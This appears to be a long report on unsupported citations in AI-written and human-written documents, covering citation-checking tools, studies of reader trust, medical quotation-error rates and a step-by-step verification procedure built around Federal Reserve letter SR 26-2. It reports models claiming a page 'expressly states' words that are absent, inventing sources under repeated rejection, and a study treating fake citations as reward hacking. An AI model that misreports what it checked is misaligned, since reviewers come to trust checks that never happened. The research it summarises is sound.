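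On 185 questions, GANDR reached 70.8% "strict" accuracy, against 59.5% for the best alternative, a single model that used the same format and checked its own work. An answer passed if an AI judge accepted its conclusion and every citation led to one of the retrieved passages, so the test did not check whether those passages supported the claims that cited them.

The audit did not improve accuracy either, according to Qian and colleagues, who attribute the lead to the drafting instructions and the release rule. In 98.6% of runs, the system released the first draft because its format was correct, regardless of what the auditor had found, and no draft passed because of rewriting. The lead also shrank to about three percentage points with GPT-5.4, which followed the citation format more reliably without help.

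The audit does give the reader a record. One answer stated that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property and cited clause 9, which is about revenue sharing. No single clause could have supported that claim, because it was about what the whole contract left out. The auditor marked the claim as unsupported, but the system still released the answer, with the mark attached. On a sample of 148 claims, the auditor caught 88% of those that two legally trained annotators considered under-supported, and 80% of its flags were correct.

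When Qian and colleagues used the audit to force rewrites, requiring drafts to pass a demanding support threshold before release, strict accuracy fell to 48.1% because repeated rewriting degraded the answers. Varga similarly predicts that a user who keeps rejecting an answer and asking for a more specific source will eventually get an invented one. Varga did not test this, and the GANDR result may have other causes. Still, that result is a reason to show a failed check to a person instead of sending the draft back to the model until it passes.

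### What a model should say about a document it has not read

When a model recalls a document but has not opened it, it should tell the user which details it is recalling and which it has confirmed. For SR 26-2, it could write: "I recall that this letter replaced SR 11-7, but I have not opened it and cannot confirm what it says about validation." The user then has a lead and knows which part to check. The model should not add a page number or quotation marks, because both imply that someone has looked at the text.

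In a related proposal, Wallat and colleagues argue that a statement a model makes from memory should carry no citation or should name "model memory" as its source. Rakhmasari and colleagues told the models that wrote their candidate answers to put "no specific provision identified" after any claim for which the models could not identify a provision. Allowing models to say this does not always work. The models in Alrajeh's test were allowed to answer that no article existed, but they often cited one anyway.

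Telling users whether the model read a source is also more useful than giving them a confidence score, because they can act on knowing that the model never opened the letter. But a model's own account of its sources may be wrong too, as the Nixon passage suggests. The software around the model can keep a more reliable record by logging the files it fetches. That record should show which part of each document was fetched, because a system that fetched only the web page for SR 26-2 has read the cover letter and none of the guidance.

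## How well software detects unsupported citations

The simplest citation-checking software checks only whether the cited document exists. A link checker requests the cited web address and passes the link if the server returns a page, so a link to SR 26-2 would pass even if the letter did not say what a memo claimed.

A link checker can miss most unsupported citations, as Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) show in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They generated a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to quantum computing, and planted factual errors and irrelevant sources in it. Of its 624 pairs of claim and source, 98.4% had a working link and 79.3% had a source on the right subject, but only 18.4% had a source that supported the claim. About 509 of the citations therefore did not support their claims, and a link checker would have passed at least 499 of them. Because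 the errors were deliberate, the 18.4% figure does not indicate how often citations in ordinary reports support their claims.

One planted claim was that a Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, is a finite sum of terms. The citation was a working link to an online calculus textbook that covers Taylor series but describes the sum as infinite.

### What a database lookup adds

A database lookup compares a reference's title, authors and date with a catalogue. Many academic papers also have a DOI, a permanent identifier that a program can look up. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found that checking the DOI alone caught 21.8% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of good ones. It tested only bibliographic details, because judging whether a source supports a claim requires the source's full text.

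More database searches catch more faulty references but can also raise more false alarms, since a database may lack a real source. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search several databases, it caught 96.7% of faulty references, up from 83.7%. It also wrongly flagged 47.8% of good ones, up from 41.1%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that an automated lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The lookup could not distinguish a nonexistent source from one missing from its databases, and it could not determine whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers used a language model with web search to re-examine the 31,980 citations that the lookup had failed to confirm, but not those it had confirmed as real, where unsupported citations would be.

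A lookup is a better way to check whether a cited document is still in force, if the publisher's record is complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested four language models on this task. With a correct record of replacements, the models did nearly as well as a lookup. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the record, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the documents' texts, usually without flagging a problem. Labelling the record as incomplete restored most of the lost performance for three of the four models, but also brought back their false alarms. A bank that gives a checker its own list of current SR letters should therefore include a note on how complete the list is.

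### How a support checker works

A support checker isolates a claim, finds the cited passage, and checks whether it supports the claim. Suppose a memo states that SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 and that validation must come before a model's first use. The checker should separate these two claims, because the cover letter supports the first and page 8 of the attachment contradicts the second.

In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a checker for page citations in long documents and found that dividing each claim into smaller facts lowered its accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Each extra judgment was another chance to reject a good citation. The checker judges a citation only by the cited page, so a wrong page number does not pass just because the right text is nearby. It reads neighbouring pages only to suggest a better page number.

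In the final step, a checker can easily mistake a source on the same subject as the claim for one that supports it. Fan and colleagues told their judge not to infer details missing from the source or "round up" partial matches. In the test by Leung and colleagues, the models that helped label the data gave conflicting relevance labels most often when a source was on the right subject but contradicted the claim.

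### Verma's test on court opinions and briefs

Verma tested this final judgment on citations to US case law, about 2,060 from CLERC, a collection of court opinions, and about 440 from BriefMe, a collection of legal briefs. The test used only citations offered as direct support for a legal claim and left out those that merely recount a case's history or give background.

Verma treated the original citations as good and made bad ones at three levels of difficulty:

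- Easy: replace the cited case with one from an unrelated document.
- Medium: replace it with another case cited earlier in the same opinion, so that the subject is likely to be similar. The briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs needed for this.
- Hard: keep the case and change only the page number.

Each model received the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or of the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. It answered yes or no and explained why. A real check would be harder because the checker would first have to get the right text.

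Three legal analysts with litigation experience judged 23 citations from each collection without seeing the intended answers. Their judgments matched those answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some altered citations may therefore have supported their claims by chance, and a model that correctly accepted one would have been scored as missing an unsupported citation.

Verma ran fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They caught 93–100% of the easy errors across the two collections, but only 37–61% of the wrong page numbers in opinions and 52–83% of those in briefs. The briefs contained 145 citations with page numbers, so the figures for briefs are less precise. The table shows the results for six configurations on court opinions.

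| Model | Unrelated case caught | Related case caught | Wrong page caught | Good citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |

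GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table, caught the most wrong pages but also flagged more than a third of the good citations. Opus 4.6 missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages but rarely flagged a good citation, so it would suit many users better despite its lower recall. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, it caught more wrong pages in both collections and flagged slightly fewer good citations.

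### Why the models accepted wrong pages

One of the hard errors involves a 1993 appeals court opinion about securities sold to finance a Trump casino. The paragraph quotes the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context", and the correct page is 364. Verma changed the citation to page 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the case "explicitly says" that "we must consider an alleged misrepresentation within the context in which it was communicated", but those words are not on page 371.

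About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined came with a rationale that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not contain. Such a rationale is worse than a bare "yes", because a reviewer may take it as proof that the model checked the words. When GPT-5 missed an error in a paragraph that contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have revealed this.

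According to Verma, the models accept a page because it is on the right subject. Pages of one opinion usually concern the same dispute, and often the same statute. The models may also rely on memory. In another miss, GPT-5 reported finding the "exact language" of *SEC v. Chenery*, a well-known Supreme Court opinion, on page 457, although the correct page is 462. A model that learned the opinion in training could supply the words without finding them on the page, but Verma did not test this.

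Either cause could affect a check of SR 26-2, because every page of the attachment is about model risk and much of its wording resembles that of SR 11-7.

### The page-grounded prompt

Verma then rewrote the instructions to address these failures. The new prompt required the model to confirm that any quoted words appear in the supplied text, to judge the cited page rather than the case in general, and to write "expressly states" only if those words or a close paraphrase are there. Verma also added an example of a page from the right case that did not support the claim.

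Every configuration caught more wrong pages with this prompt, by 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points on opinions and 6.5 to 35.5 on briefs. GPT-5 also improved on citations without quotations, so the prompt did more than make it search for quoted words. But false positive rates rose for every configuration, by 1.0 to 24.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 36.4% of good citations in opinions, up from 11.9%.

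Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical overall and not more selective, which seems somewhat too harsh. With high reasoning on court opinions, the prompt raised GPT-5.4's recall from 59.8% to 73.2% and its false positive rate from 13.1% to 19.5%. In net terms, the model flagged a third of the errors it had previously missed but only about 7% of the good citations it had accepted, so the effect was proportionally larger on bad citations. The added false positives are still a problem for users because good citations are usually far more numerous than bad ones.

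### What these rates would mean for 1,000 citations

Suppose a bank's documents contain 1,000 citations, of which 50 are bad, and all 50 are wrong-page errors, the kind the models found hardest. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and the ordinary prompt would catch 59.8% of the bad citations, or about 30, and miss about 20. It would also wrongly flag 13.1% of the good ones, or about 124. The table repeats the calculation for the stricter prompt and for Opus 4.6, using the results on court opinions.

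| Checker | Bad caught | Bad missed | Good flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 30 | 20 | 124 | About 1 in 5 |
| GPT-5.4, stricter prompt | 37 | 13 | 185 | About 1 in 6 |
| Opus 4.6, ordinary prompt | 18 | 32 | 39 | About 1 in 3 |
| Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 26 | 24 | 48 | About 1 in 3 |

With the ordinary prompt, someone would have to read 154 flagged citations out of 1,000 to find 30 errors. The 846 unflagged citations would still contain 20 errors, or one in 42. The stricter prompt would catch about seven more errors but raise 61 more false alarms, roughly nine for each extra error. With Opus 4.6, the same change adds only slightly more than one false alarm per extra error, so the stricter prompt is much more worthwhile with that model.

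The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common errors are, so a high share may only mean that the document has many errors. If 300 of the 1,000 citations were bad, GPT-5.4 with the ordinary prompt would catch about 179 of them and miss 121. It would also flag about 92 good citations, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

### Limits for regulatory documents

Verma excluded statutes and regulations, and the test had no citations to supervisory letters. The errors were also artificial. When the page number is wrong, the case may well support the claim on another page, so the correction is simple. Many of the errors that matter for SR 26-2 are overstatements, such as adding "must" or leaving out "generally", and the test included none of these. The test also did not cover whether an authority was still in force or binding.

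In a small side test, Verma replaced the cited case with one that the original case distinguishes or criticises, which is a little like citing SR 11-7 instead of the letter that supersedes it. With the ordinary prompt, the models caught 68–100% of these substitutions, a higher rate than for wrong pages in opinions, although Verma suggests that such errors may be even harder to detect. The sets contained at most 37 citations, too few to settle whether they are.

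Supervisory letters should be easier to check in one respect. A model can read all twelve pages of the SR 26-2 attachment at once and then report whether the support is on the cited page, on another page or absent. The test also included no models newer than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Checkers that find the source themselves

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave models search tools and made them find the cited opinions. Their 1,300 test entries combined excerpts from real briefs, half of them with planted errors, and statements that language models had written about what a case decided. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors with the tools and 58.2% without. Its recall varied by type of error:

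| Error | Recall of GPT-5 with search tools |
|---|---|
| Quotation with one or two words changed | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% |

The result for quotations is much better than Verma's failure analysis might suggest. Searching the opinions probably helped, since GPT-5 spent 38.9% of its actions searching or reading opinions it had already retrieved. The result for misrepresented content needs more caution. The test entries included 300 statements by language models about a case's main holding, of which 258 were wrong, and a misstated main holding is probably easier to catch than a missing qualification.

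Only 40.8% of GPT-5's flags were correct. For Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code, running the newer Claude Opus 4.8, 76.1% of flags were correct, but it caught only 62.8% of the errors. Newer software therefore still involves a tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms.

Some of the failures came from gaps in the free database that the models searched. It lacked 132 correct citations in the test set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5. About a fifth of the opinions retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which partly explains why the models did poorly on citations to the wrong page. Missing sources should be less of a problem for SR letters, because the Federal Reserve publishes them for free. A checker that retrieves the web version of the guidance could still have trouble with page numbers taken from the PDF.

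### Entailment models and page images

An entailment model is a program trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It is smaller than a large language model and usually cheaper to run, and it returns a score that the user turns into a pass or fail. Qian and colleagues compared several such models with AtomCite on 928 test citations to scanned business and legal documents. Of those citations, 318 were good.

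| Checker | Correct verdicts | Good citations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AtomCite with a large language model | 93.0–93.7% | 90.4–91.0% |
| HHEM | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| MiniCheck | 82.9% | 57.5% |
| AlignScore | 76.0% | 33.0% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 72.8% | 81.4% |

A program that rejected every citation would have been right 66% of the time, so the lower accuracy scores are less impressive than they seem. MiniCheck rejected more than 40% of the supported citations.

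AtomCite had an advantage because it reads an image of the page as well as its text. Software that converts a scan to text can lose a table cell, a stamp or a signature, and a text-only checker may then reject a good citation. Among model-generated citations that human reviewers judged good, a text-only version of AtomCite rejected 44–49%, while the full system rejected 5–12%. Page images may add little for recent SR letters, which have a proper text layer, but Qian and colleagues did not test documents of that kind. The images could matter for older guidance that survives only as a scan.

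The full system also caught 97–99% of the confirmed errors in that set, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are far above Verma's, but the tasks differ. A typical claim in that set states an answer found on one page of a form or report, whereas a legal principle may need interpretation. Every error AtomCite missed was a citation that partly supported its claim. An overstated paraphrase of SR 26-2 would often fall into that group.

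More expensive models may not be much better at detecting unsupported citations. Leung and colleagues compared eight language models as judges of factual support and found no statistically significant difference between them, even though the most expensive cost almost 50 times as much as the cheapest. Two of the eight had helped label the test data, which may have inflated their scores.

### CiteGuard and the search for a better source

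*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a passage with its citation removed and searches for the paper that the passage should cite. On 130 computer science excerpts, the system named the original paper 68.1% of the time with its best model, compared with 69.2% for people. This is a different task from checking a supplied citation. If the system names a different paper, the original citation may still be correct, because several papers may support the same claim.

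Their preliminary test comes closer to checking whether a source supports a claim. They asked GPT-4o to judge citations that human authors had chosen, and it accepted only 16–17% of the correct ones when given abstracts and 36–38% when given full papers. The researchers attribute this partly to a lack of specialist knowledge, since small differences in terminology led the model to reject good sources.

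CiteGuard could help a writer find a replacement for an unsupported citation. It searches Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, so a writer citing bank guidance would have to connect it to a collection of regulatory documents.

### Where exact string matching works

A program can check a quotation without a language model by searching the cited document for the exact text. Finding a long quotation there confirms the wording, and finding it on the cited page also confirms the page number. This is the most dependable automated check for quotations, and it takes very little computation.

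A failed search is less conclusive than a successful one, because the quotation may still be accurate. Writers legitimately put a changed letter in brackets or replace omitted words with dots, and either prevents an exact match. So does a line-break hyphen, a different style of quotation mark, a sentence that runs over a page break, an error in a scanned text, or a misprint such as "real-word" in SR 26-2. A better program ignores differences in spacing and punctuation, then searches separately for the unbroken stretches between brackets and dots. It should still show the nearest passage to a person, because loose matching could miss a small change that matters, such as "must" for "may".

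Even a perfect match shows only that the source contains the quoted words. For example, the word "occurs" is on page 8 of the SR 26-2 attachment, but a memo that quotes it without "generally" overstates the guidance. String matching also cannot check paraphrases, such as those left in the corrected *Leiske* brief.

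## What studies of readers and reviewers show

When software misses an unsupported citation, a human reader can still catch it by opening the source. Experiments with chatbot answers suggest that few readers open the sources, and that merely seeing a citation makes people more inclined to trust an answer.

### Trust in answers that carry citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either the top Google results for the answer or links from other people's questions.

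Answers scored an average of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's summary, citations also raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for that is weak. In the main regression, a relevant citation added 0.39 points and a random one added only about 0.13. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, and the published code treats a person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

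Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide stronger evidence from 4,927 participants representative of US adults. Participants saw AI-written answers from Google to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Reference links increased their trust and willingness to share the answer, and the increase was the same for valid links as for broken or invented ones. Participants trusted a text less when told that AI had written it, so they were not simply credulous.

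Neither experiment tested citations to a real document that is on the right subject but does not support the claim. A citation to SR 26-2 for a yearly validation requirement, for example, would look more convincing than a random link, so it would probably reassure readers at least as much, but this is an inference.

### What happens to trust when readers look

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. They tended to rate those answers lower, but this is a correlation, and people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. When participants checked random citations, the answers scored 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citations. Seeing a random link also did not lower participants' trust in later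 answers.

A later pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park exaggerates these findings. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, their 2025 workshop paper hosted by the Korean university KAIST, states that about 25% of ChatGPT's citations fail to support the answer. They add that users who check such citations report "sharply lower trust". For this they cite Ding and colleagues and a paper by Zhang and Zhao in *JMIR Medical Education*.

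The 25% cannot come from Ding and colleagues, who attached Google results to ChatGPT's answers and never examined ChatGPT's own citations. It may come from the other reference, Zhang and Zhao, which is worth checking before using the figure. "Sharply lower" also overstates a correlation in which checked random citations did about as well as no citations. The paper on mismatched citations puts both references at the end of the sentence, so a reader cannot tell which one is meant to support which half.

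The pilot's own experiment had six participants, who decided whether to accept a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. When they opened the source, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. This suggests that people use what they find, at least when the mismatch is obvious. The other results are less reliable. When participants did not open the source, the published rates imply that they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of those with a matching one. This is hard to explain, because they could not have known which citations matched.

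### How often people open the links

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. The researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April, so they may have missed some clicks. Many of these searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking.

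In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The task gave the students a reason to check the references, though the researchers did not mention them. The students rarely opened the references, yet they rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots.

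| Study | Participants | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults using Google | Clicking a cited source | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people shown citations | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students judging accuracy | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest rate |
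| Sohn and colleagues | 6 adults answering a quiz | Clicking "View Source" | 30%, or 70% if the answer expressed doubt |

Even these low rates overstate how often people check whether a source supports the claim, because someone who clicks a link to SR 26-2 would still have to open the attachment and find the passage.

Software design can affect how often people check AI answers. In Sohn and colleagues' pilot, adding "I'm not sure" to an answer more than doubled the rate of checking. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence behind an AI system's verdicts easy to inspect, and non-experts consistently used it. They used it less when the system also gave a written explanation, but returned to it if the explanation seemed flawed. This is a concern for citation checkers, whose written rationales can sound confident when they are wrong.

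Two experiments in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let readers see how a chatbot had derived each claim about a dataset. When the software also highlighted inconsistencies, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate than they did with no explanation. A bank could do the same only if its software had already found the inconsistencies.

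### Sixteen researchers at work

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers (11 doctoral students and 5 postdoctoral researchers) using chatbots for research tasks they had already planned. The participants thought aloud for half an hour while they worked and did not know that the study was about verification.

Participants checked most carefully when looking for literature. Some searched Google Scholar to confirm that a paper existed, then judged it by its journal or author. Others opened the paper to find a particular claim, usually because something in the answer conflicted with what they knew or did not sound like the source.

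Participants skipped many other checks and often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. Six reported inaccuracies but accepted them, including one who saw that the chatbot had named the wrong version of an AI model and said it "kind of doesn't matter". A bank employee who felt the same way about SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 would accept a citation to superseded guidance. Several participants postponed checking until they needed the information for their own writing, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this need may never arise.

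Some who tried to check found that links led to missing or unrelated pages, and chatbots seldom showed where in a source a claim appeared. Searching for a phrase often failed because the chatbot had reworded it. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and succeeded only after removing the word "theory".

The same participant looked up one of the chatbot's quotations and found its two halves in separate sentences of one paragraph. The participant was satisfied with that and did not check the next two quotations. A stricter reader might have objected that the chatbot had joined two sentences into one quotation.

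Visani Scozzi and colleagues use the term "illusion of relevance" for sources that seem to fit the question but do not support the implied claim. One participant said the title of such a paper "was quite relevant", so only reading the paper revealed the problem. Subject experts noticed small discrepancies, while newcomers often checked nothing. If the same is true in banks, employees who are new to the subject have the greatest need to open SR 26-2 but are the least likely to do so.

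Sixteen volunteers are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers could not observe quick, unspoken decisions to accept an answer. The study is still the closest of these studies to professional work, since none of them tested lawyers, auditors, clinicians or compliance staff. Court cases such as *Leiske* and the Sullivan & Cromwell matter cannot be used to estimate a rate either.

### How often people misreport sources without AI

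Medical researchers have studied unsupported citations in journal articles since the 1980s. They call these "quotation errors", although most involve a paraphrase rather than a direct quotation. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies, all published before 2023, covering about 32,000 citations. They estimate that 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%.

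About half of these errors were major, affecting 8.0% of all citations. For example, one article stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but the sources it cited never mentioned the condition. Another 7.8% of citations had minor errors, such as an article that referred to 42 patients when its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Some studies also counted as errors citations to a review that only repeats another paper's finding.

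An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a much higher total of 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%. The later figure is lower because errors were counted differently, not because authors became more careful. Many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, but an article can cite one reference several times. If an article cites each of its 100 references 1.56 times on average, 25 errors are 25% of its references but only 16% of its 156 citations. Recalculating the 2015 data by citation gives 17.0%, and Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over four decades.

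*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) made a similar correction and found an error rate of 14.5%. The true rate could also be higher than either estimate. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of citations for 22 of the studies, and the other 24 had an average error rate of 21.5%.

### What the human error rate excuses

In Jeong's test of biomedical answers, 15.9% of the models' real citations pointed to the wrong paper. This kind of error is closer to the major errors in human citations, at 8.0%, than to the overall 16.9%, which includes minor errors. On that basis, the models' rate would be about twice the human rate. The comparison is rough because Jeong deliberately chose unsolved research questions, while the human figure comes from finished articles, most of them peer-reviewed.

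The human error rate is a good reason not to treat every unsupported citation as a sign of AI use or dishonesty. Baethge and Jergas point out that time pressure and misreading can cause such citations. Because people make them too, a bank should check memos written by people and not reject an AI tool merely because it makes some errors.

A false statement about SR 26-2 misleads a reader who relies on it to the same degree whether a person or a model wrote it. In an earlier study by Baethge, only 5% of wrong citations were of negligible importance to the article's message. A model can produce citations much faster than a person can, so even at an equal error rate it could leave reviewers with many more errors to find. A person who has misread a letter can usually say which passage they had in mind, but a model that never had the text may invent one.

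There is no comparable human error rate for supervisory letters. The OCC's account of banks that misread SR 11-7 comes closest, but it has no count.

### Why reviewers miss these errors

The best-tested explanation is that a citation reassures readers just by being there. Li and Aral's experiment shows this for links in general, and in the think-aloud study, relevant titles misled researchers. No experiment covered here tested whether a genuine regulatory document has the same effect.

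A second explanation is that the false claim sounds like the document it cites. In the think-aloud study, participants sometimes went back to a source because the wording seemed unlike the author's. A false claim written in the usual language of bank guidance would not give a reviewer that reason to check. This explanation is an inference from a few observations.

Checking whether a source supports a claim also takes more work than checking whether the source exists. *GhostCite* (2026) gives some idea of how much software can reduce the work of checking existence. The researchers extracted about 2.2 million citations from 56,381 computer science papers, and automated title searches left only 2,530 for people to review. Even so, sixteen trained assistants needed about a month to check each one at least twice. The study did not check support or measure how long that would take, so the size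 of the difference is an inference, but there is little doubt that checking support takes more work.

The only evidence that each reviewer assumes someone else has read the source comes from court cases, chiefly the Illinois one and perhaps *Leiske*. A bank could test this with little effort by planting a few unsupported citations in a draft and telling only half the reviewers that a colleague had already checked the sources.

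## How to verify what a cited source says

An unsupported citation can pass review if every reviewer assumes that a colleague has read the source. Under the procedure below, one named person checks each citation against the source and records the result. The steps are the same whether a person or a language model wrote the draft.

### Seven steps for one citation

1. Split the sentence into single claims. A sentence about SR 26-2 may give the right date and the wrong scope, and a reviewer who confirms the date can easily pass the whole sentence. Stop splitting once each claim has a single answer.
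2. Get the document from the body that issued it. The draft's link may lead to a law firm's summary or an old copy, and the draft's own summary is what the reviewer is testing. For SR 26-2, download both the cover letter and the attachment from the Federal Reserve's website.
3. Check the status and version. A superseded letter can support a claim perfectly and still be the wrong source for what applies today. If the claim is about an earlier year, use the version that was in force then.
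4. Find the passage. Start at the pinpoint and read the paragraphs on either side, where writers often put qualifications. If the draft has no pinpoint, ask the writer for one, because someone who has read the document can usually supply it quickly.
5. Read the definitions, scope section and footnotes that govern the passage. They can narrow or reverse its meaning, as the footnote on generative AI does for SR 26-2's definition of a model.
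6. Compare the claim with the passage word by word. Overstated claims are usually on the right subject, so a general impression that the two match is not enough.
7. Record the result, with the pinpoint and the few words that decided it. Another person can then repeat the check by reading a sentence or two.

The table below lists the points to compare in step 6. The mistaken claims are made up, and the right-hand column gives what the Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote in the SR 26-2 attachment.

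| Compare | Mistaken claim | What the attachment contains |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The bank itself has to validate models it buys from vendors | "Internal or outside parties" can validate them (page 11) |
| What they do | Internal audit validates the models | Internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective (page 10) |
| The verb | Internal audit must not repeat validation work | Internal audit "would generally not duplicate" it (page 10) |
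| Quantities | The guidance is aimed at banks with $30 billion or more | "Over $30 billion", which leaves out a bank with exactly that amount (pages 2–3) |
| Dates | Banks have a year to comply | An issue date, but no compliance date |
| Exceptions | Every model needs the same testing | Testing "may be more limited" for less important models (page 6) |

A reviewer who has checked the citations can prove it with a dated entry for each one, which is better evidence than a description of how they usually work. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the New York case with the narrow definition of a fabricated citation, the judge ordered the lawyer to explain in detail how she had drafted two briefs. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that she described her "typical" process, in which she checks citations by hand against legal databases and confirms that each authority supports her point. The judge found it obviously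 false that she had done this for the two briefs, because looking up any of the invented cases would have shown that it did not exist.

### A full record for the $30 billion claim

Suppose a memo at a small bank states that SR 26-2 exempts every bank with $30 billion or less in assets. The claim is easy to believe because the threshold is real and appears at the top of the cover letter. A completed record could look like this:

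| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | SR 26-2 exempts every bank with $30 billion or less in assets |
| Document | SR 26-2, cover letter and attachment, April 17, 2026, from the Federal Reserve's website |
| Status | In force when checked; replaced SR 11-7 and SR 21-8 |
| Pinpoint | Attachment, section II, second paragraph (pages 2–3) |
| Also read | Applicability line on the cover letter; disclaimer on page 2; footnotes 1 and 2 |
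| Result | Contradicted |
| Deciding words | "in some situations, this guidance also may be relevant" |
| Repair | Rewrite from the source |

The agencies expect the guidance to be "most relevant" to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in total assets, and they write of "generally excluding" smaller ones. This would support a claim that SR 26-2 generally excludes smaller banks. But in the next sentence, the agencies say the guidance may still be relevant to smaller organizations with significant exposure to model risk, either because their models are numerous and complex or because they do business outside traditional community banking. The word "every" in the memo contradicts that sentence.

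"Exempts" is also wrong. It implies that larger banks have a duty that smaller ones don't, but the disclaimer on page 2 applies to banks of every size. In footnote 1, the agencies also reserve the right to act on unsafe practices, with no asset threshold, so regulators could still object to the models of a bank with $10 billion in assets.

"Every bank" is also too broad, because the cover letter's applicability line refers only to organizations that the Federal Reserve regulates. For a national bank, the OCC's bulletin would be the better citation.

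Someone who checks only the cover letter will find the "most relevant" line but neither the general exclusion nor the exception to it. In the attachment, a reader who stops at "generally excluding" will also miss the exception. A text search of the attachment for "over $30 billion" can miss the phrase because it runs across the end of page 2, and in text extracted from the PDF, footnote 1 falls between "$30" and "billion".

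An accurate version would be: "The Federal Reserve expects SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in total assets. The guidance generally excludes smaller organizations, but it may be relevant to those with significant exposure to model risk." This is longer than the original, but it shows that the bank still has to determine whether its own exposure is significant, which the false claim obscured.

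### How to show that a document is silent

Suppose another memo claims that, under SR 26-2, a bank's board of directors approves its policy on models. The reviewer finds no such passage at the cited location and has to check whether the document covers the point elsewhere.

A reader can start by searching the document for the claim's main words and their synonyms. In SR 26-2, every result for "board" refers to the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, and the only result for "director" is the job title of the official who signed the cover letter. Searches for "senior management" and "executive" find nothing. A search for "approve" finds a phrase on page 9 about what happens before and after "a model is approved for use", but the agencies do not say who approves it.

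A search cannot settle the question, because the agencies may have described the same duty in words the reviewer did not think of. The reviewer should next read the part of the document where the point would belong, which here is section VI on governance and controls. There the agencies call it sound practice to name the people responsible for key activities, and they discuss internal audit, but they give no task to a board of directors. Last, the reviewer should check the footnotes and any attachments. The SR 26-2 attachment has only twelve pages, so reading all of it is quicker than deciding which pages matter.

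The record should list the search terms and the parts the reviewer read in full, so the entry for a rulebook of several hundred pages might be "not addressed in chapter 4". If a complete search of SR 26-2 doesn't find the duty claimed for the board, that shows only that SR 26-2 is the wrong citation, since a law or the bank's own policy may still give the board that duty.

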